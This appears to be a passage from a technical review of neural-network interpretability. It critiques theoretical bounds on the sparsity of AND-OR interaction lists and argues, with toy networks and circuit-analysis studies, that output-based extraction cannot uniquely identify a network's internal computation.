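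Ren and colleagues tested the last two conditions on 1,000 sentences with each of three language models: OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. The average rose steadily for 84.5 to 89.9 per cent of the sentences, and the mean p was between 1.11 and 1.18. At p = 1.18, an input with half its variables masked must keep, on average, at least 44 per cent of the full input's output.

These conditions limit the number of interactions through the totals for each order. If A(k) is the sum of all AND effects of order k, then

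$$\bar u(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, A(k)$$

Among masked samples with m unmasked variables, the fraction is the share that triggers a given group of k variables. Because the averages behave regularly, the totals A(k) can't be too large.

Many large effects can still add up to a small total if they cancel. Ren and colleagues therefore define η for each order as the total divided by the sum of the absolute effects. If the effects of order two add up to 6 and η is 0.5, their absolute values add up to 12, so at most 120 of them can reach a salience threshold of 0.1.

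For the three language models and a small network for tabular data, the theorem's bound averaged between 184 and 293 of the 1,024 possible interactions. The actual number averaged between 29 and 54. The test used ten variables and capped the order at nine, so the first condition excluded only the interaction among all ten.

The conditions on the averages do not imply sparsity without a limit on cancellation. Suppose a network adds ten variables, each worth 1. For each order from one to nine, we can add 0.5 to the AND effects of half the groups and subtract 0.5 from those of the other half, leaving out one group when the number of groups is odd. The changes cancel within each order, so every average stays the same, but the AND-only list now has 1,020 effects of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

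This does not contradict the theorem, since η is zero for orders two to nine, which makes the bound infinite. But it does show how heavily the bound depends on η. Ren and colleagues do not derive η's value from the three conditions, and they acknowledge that the bound is much higher when positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

Cheng and colleagues noted in 2024 that the theory also did not cover mixed lists. A short AND-only list is a mixed list with no OR effects, so a short mixed list exists whenever the AND-only list is short. But minimising the L1 penalty does not necessarily return that list.

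Zhang and colleagues' 2026 analysis covers mixed lists and drops the cap on order. It keeps the condition that the average output rises with the number of unmasked variables, and adds a smoothness condition:

$$\left|\bar v^{(k+2)} - 2\bar v^{(k+1)} + \bar v^{(k)}\right| \leq \frac{C}{n}$$

Here v̄⁽ᵏ⁾ is the average output with k unmasked variables, and C is a constant. The left-hand side measures how much the average gain from unmasking one more variable changes from one step to the next.

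For each sequence of averages, Zhang and colleagues calculate M, the smallest sum of absolute order totals that can reproduce the averages to within ε. AND and OR effects have separate totals. The bound on the number of effects larger than ε is then

$$U = \frac{M}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

where η is now the sum of the absolute order totals divided by the sum of all absolute effects. Its mean was 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers. It exceeded 0.1 on 96.6 per cent of the language-model samples and 86.9 per cent of the image samples.

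If an input has a gap of 1 between its full and fully masked outputs, and ε is 0.02, then M is at least 0.98. With the mean values of η, the bound is then at least 130 interactions for a language model and 198 for an image classifier. Both bounds are well below the 2,048 possible effects but above the averages that Zhang and colleagues observed.

Because M is a minimum, this bound guarantees the count only for lists whose order totals are that small. Zhang and colleagues estimate typical values of M from 10,000 random sequences per setting and report the 95th percentile, which leaves out the worst cases.

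Neither analysis identifies which groups interact. With ten variables, there are 11 averages, and renaming the variables changes none of them. A network that computes x₁∧x₂ therefore has the same averages and the same bound as one that computes x₃∧x₄.

The bound doesn't distinguish between tied lists either. The averages for x₁ + x₂ rise smoothly from 0 to 1 to 2. M depends only on these averages, so it is the same for the list of separate effects and the list with an AND and an OR. No effects cancel in either list, so η is 1 for both, and the bounds are equal.

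### Two networks with the same outputs

Even perfect knowledge of the outputs can leave the internal steps open. Suppose one network, the adder, outputs x₁ + x₂ directly. Another network has two internal units, whose values it adds:

- an AND unit, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- an OR unit, min(1, x₁ + x₂)

| Variables kept | Adder's output | AND unit | OR unit | Two-unit network's output | Output with the AND unit held at 0 |
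|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two networks have identical masked outputs, so an extraction procedure that uses only those outputs and has fixed settings must return the same list for both. A list of two separate effects correctly describes the adder's steps but not the two-unit network's, while a list of an AND and an OR describes the two-unit network's steps but not the adder's. If the procedure uses random starting values, it is as likely to return a given list for one network as for the other.

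Changing the baseline values can't distinguish the networks. Let s = x₁ + x₂. If s is at most 1, the AND unit gives 0 and the OR unit gives s. If s is greater than 1, they give s − 1 and 1. The sum is s in both cases, so the networks give the same output for all real inputs. A different output scale or vocabulary can't distinguish them either, because it would be applied to the same outputs.

In their study of training, Ren and colleagues interpret a non-zero AND effect to mean that the network's whole function must equivalently encode an AND relationship, even if no single neuron represents it. This holds once an analyst has fixed the AND-OR split. But in the example, the function x₁ + x₂ has an AND effect under one split and none under another, so the function alone does not require one.

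Extracting interactions from an inner layer, as Cheng and colleagues do with a linear classifier, does not solve the problem if the linear readout learns to reproduce the final output. The readout would give the AND unit and the OR unit a weight of 1 each, so its output would again be x₁ + x₂ and would not distinguish the networks.

Larger families of networks with the same outputs also exist. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) studies networks whose layers are all linear. Changing the weights of such a two-layer network can continuously change its hidden activity without changing its outputs. These solutions differ in their sensitivity to noise. The toy networks also differ in how they respond to damage. Removing the AND unit turns the two-unit network into a pure OR, a change with no counterpart in the adder.

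### A compact description of behaviour

If a primitive is just an item in a compact description of behaviour, the network's outputs on masked inputs are the right evidence and its internal steps do not matter. Both lists for x₁ + x₂ qualify as sets of primitives, and an analyst can choose whichever is more convenient. The analyst still needs to show that the list is short and accurate because of some regularity in this network's outputs.

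One test is to extract the interactions from some of the masked samples and use them to predict the network's outputs on the others. Comparing their accuracy with that of other descriptions of the same length would show whether AND and OR effects are especially good terms for describing the network.

Another useful control would shuffle the outputs among masked samples with the same number of unmasked variables. This breaks the connection between outputs and particular groups of variables but leaves all the averages unchanged, so the shuffled outputs satisfy the 2026 criteria exactly as well as the originals. If the shuffled outputs needed much longer lists, the short original list would reflect more than smoothly rising averages. Zhang and colleagues do not report this control in their main text or methods.

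Chen and colleagues' appeal to Occam's razor is reasonable for a compact description, but it can point away from the network's actual steps. Suppose a network computes

$$0.2x_1 + 0.8(x_1 \wedge x_2) + 0.8(x_1 \vee x_2)$$

with a separate internal unit for each term. Its outputs are the same as those of x₁ + 0.8x₂, which has only two effects. The shorter list describes the behaviour better, although the network uses three units to produce it.

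### A pattern common to good solutions

Chen and colleagues require that networks share an interaction, which fits a different meaning of "primitive", a pattern common to good solutions to a task. Evidence for such a pattern must come from several networks that perform the task well. They should be trained on different data, and the analyst should extract each network's list separately so that the method does not push the lists toward agreement. Networks that perform the task badly are a useful comparison, because a pattern they also share may have little to do with success.

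Zhang and colleagues' comparison with neurons is weaker evidence than it appears, because neurons have no common labels across networks. Two language models that receive the same sentence have the same words as variables, so an analyst can match their interactions directly. But reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, does not change a network's outputs. Interactions would therefore seem to transfer perfectly between a network and a reordered copy, while comparing neurons by position could find almost no agreement.

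Agreement can also come from how networks learn. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows this for the similarity structure of hidden activity, meaning which inputs produce similar activity. Two networks that learn from the same data, starting from small random weights, end up with identical similarity structure because both find the solution with the smallest weights. Other networks can perform the same task with very different similarity structure.

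A shared interaction could similarly reflect a bias of the training method rather than what the task requires. Changing the size of the starting weights or the training method, as well as the data, would help distinguish the two. An interaction that persisted across all these changes would be a strong candidate for a common pattern, although it could still be tied with an equally good alternative.

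### A step in the network's own computation

To show that an interaction is a step in the network's computation, a researcher has to examine and change the network's internal activity. In a common test, the interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input but replaces the activity of some components with their activity on another input. If those components carry a particular piece of information, the output should change as if only that information had changed.

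*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) applies this test to 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The networks learned to track whether a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that passed the test with a success rate above 0.9 contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Networks that performed equally well therefore had different circuits (sets of components that together carry out a task).

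These networks also show that a simple mechanism need not produce a short list of interactions. Ren and colleagues say that interactions may not be sparse on the same odd-or-even task. They exclude a related function from their theory partly because, in their view, parity involves no inference patterns. Yet each of the 30 networks carried the parity in at most four units. A long AND-OR list can therefore mean that AND and OR interactions are poorly suited to describing the computation, even when the network follows a clear procedure.

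Internal tests do not guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean functions and exhaustively listed the possible explanations. They tried finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and also proposing an algorithm and then locating it in the network. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The researchers also found perfect implementations of two competing algorithms in the same network.

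The closest outside argument to the problem with interaction lists comes from Méloux and colleagues, who call a method identifiable if only one explanation meets its standards. By that definition, minimising the L1 penalty is not identifiable when two different lists tie for the lowest penalty. Their result also means that replacing output-based extraction with circuit analysis would not automatically solve the problem.

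The difficulty also arises outside toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Controlled changes to the inputs led the search to return structurally different circuits that performed the same function interchangeably. A researcher who saw only the structures might conclude that the model had a specialised circuit for each kind of input.

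*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero and replacing their activity with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. This resembles the baseline problem in interaction extraction, since neuron tests and interaction extraction both require a choice of what "absent" means.

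Internal evidence can still rule out particular claims. If an extracted AND interaction is a step in the computation, a researcher should be able to find the components that compute it and predict what happens when they are disabled. Disabling the AND unit in the two-unit network should lower the output from 2 to 1 when both variables are unmasked and leave it unchanged on the other three masked samples. The adder has no component that passes this test, because removing either variable's contribution also changes the output when only that variable is unmasked.
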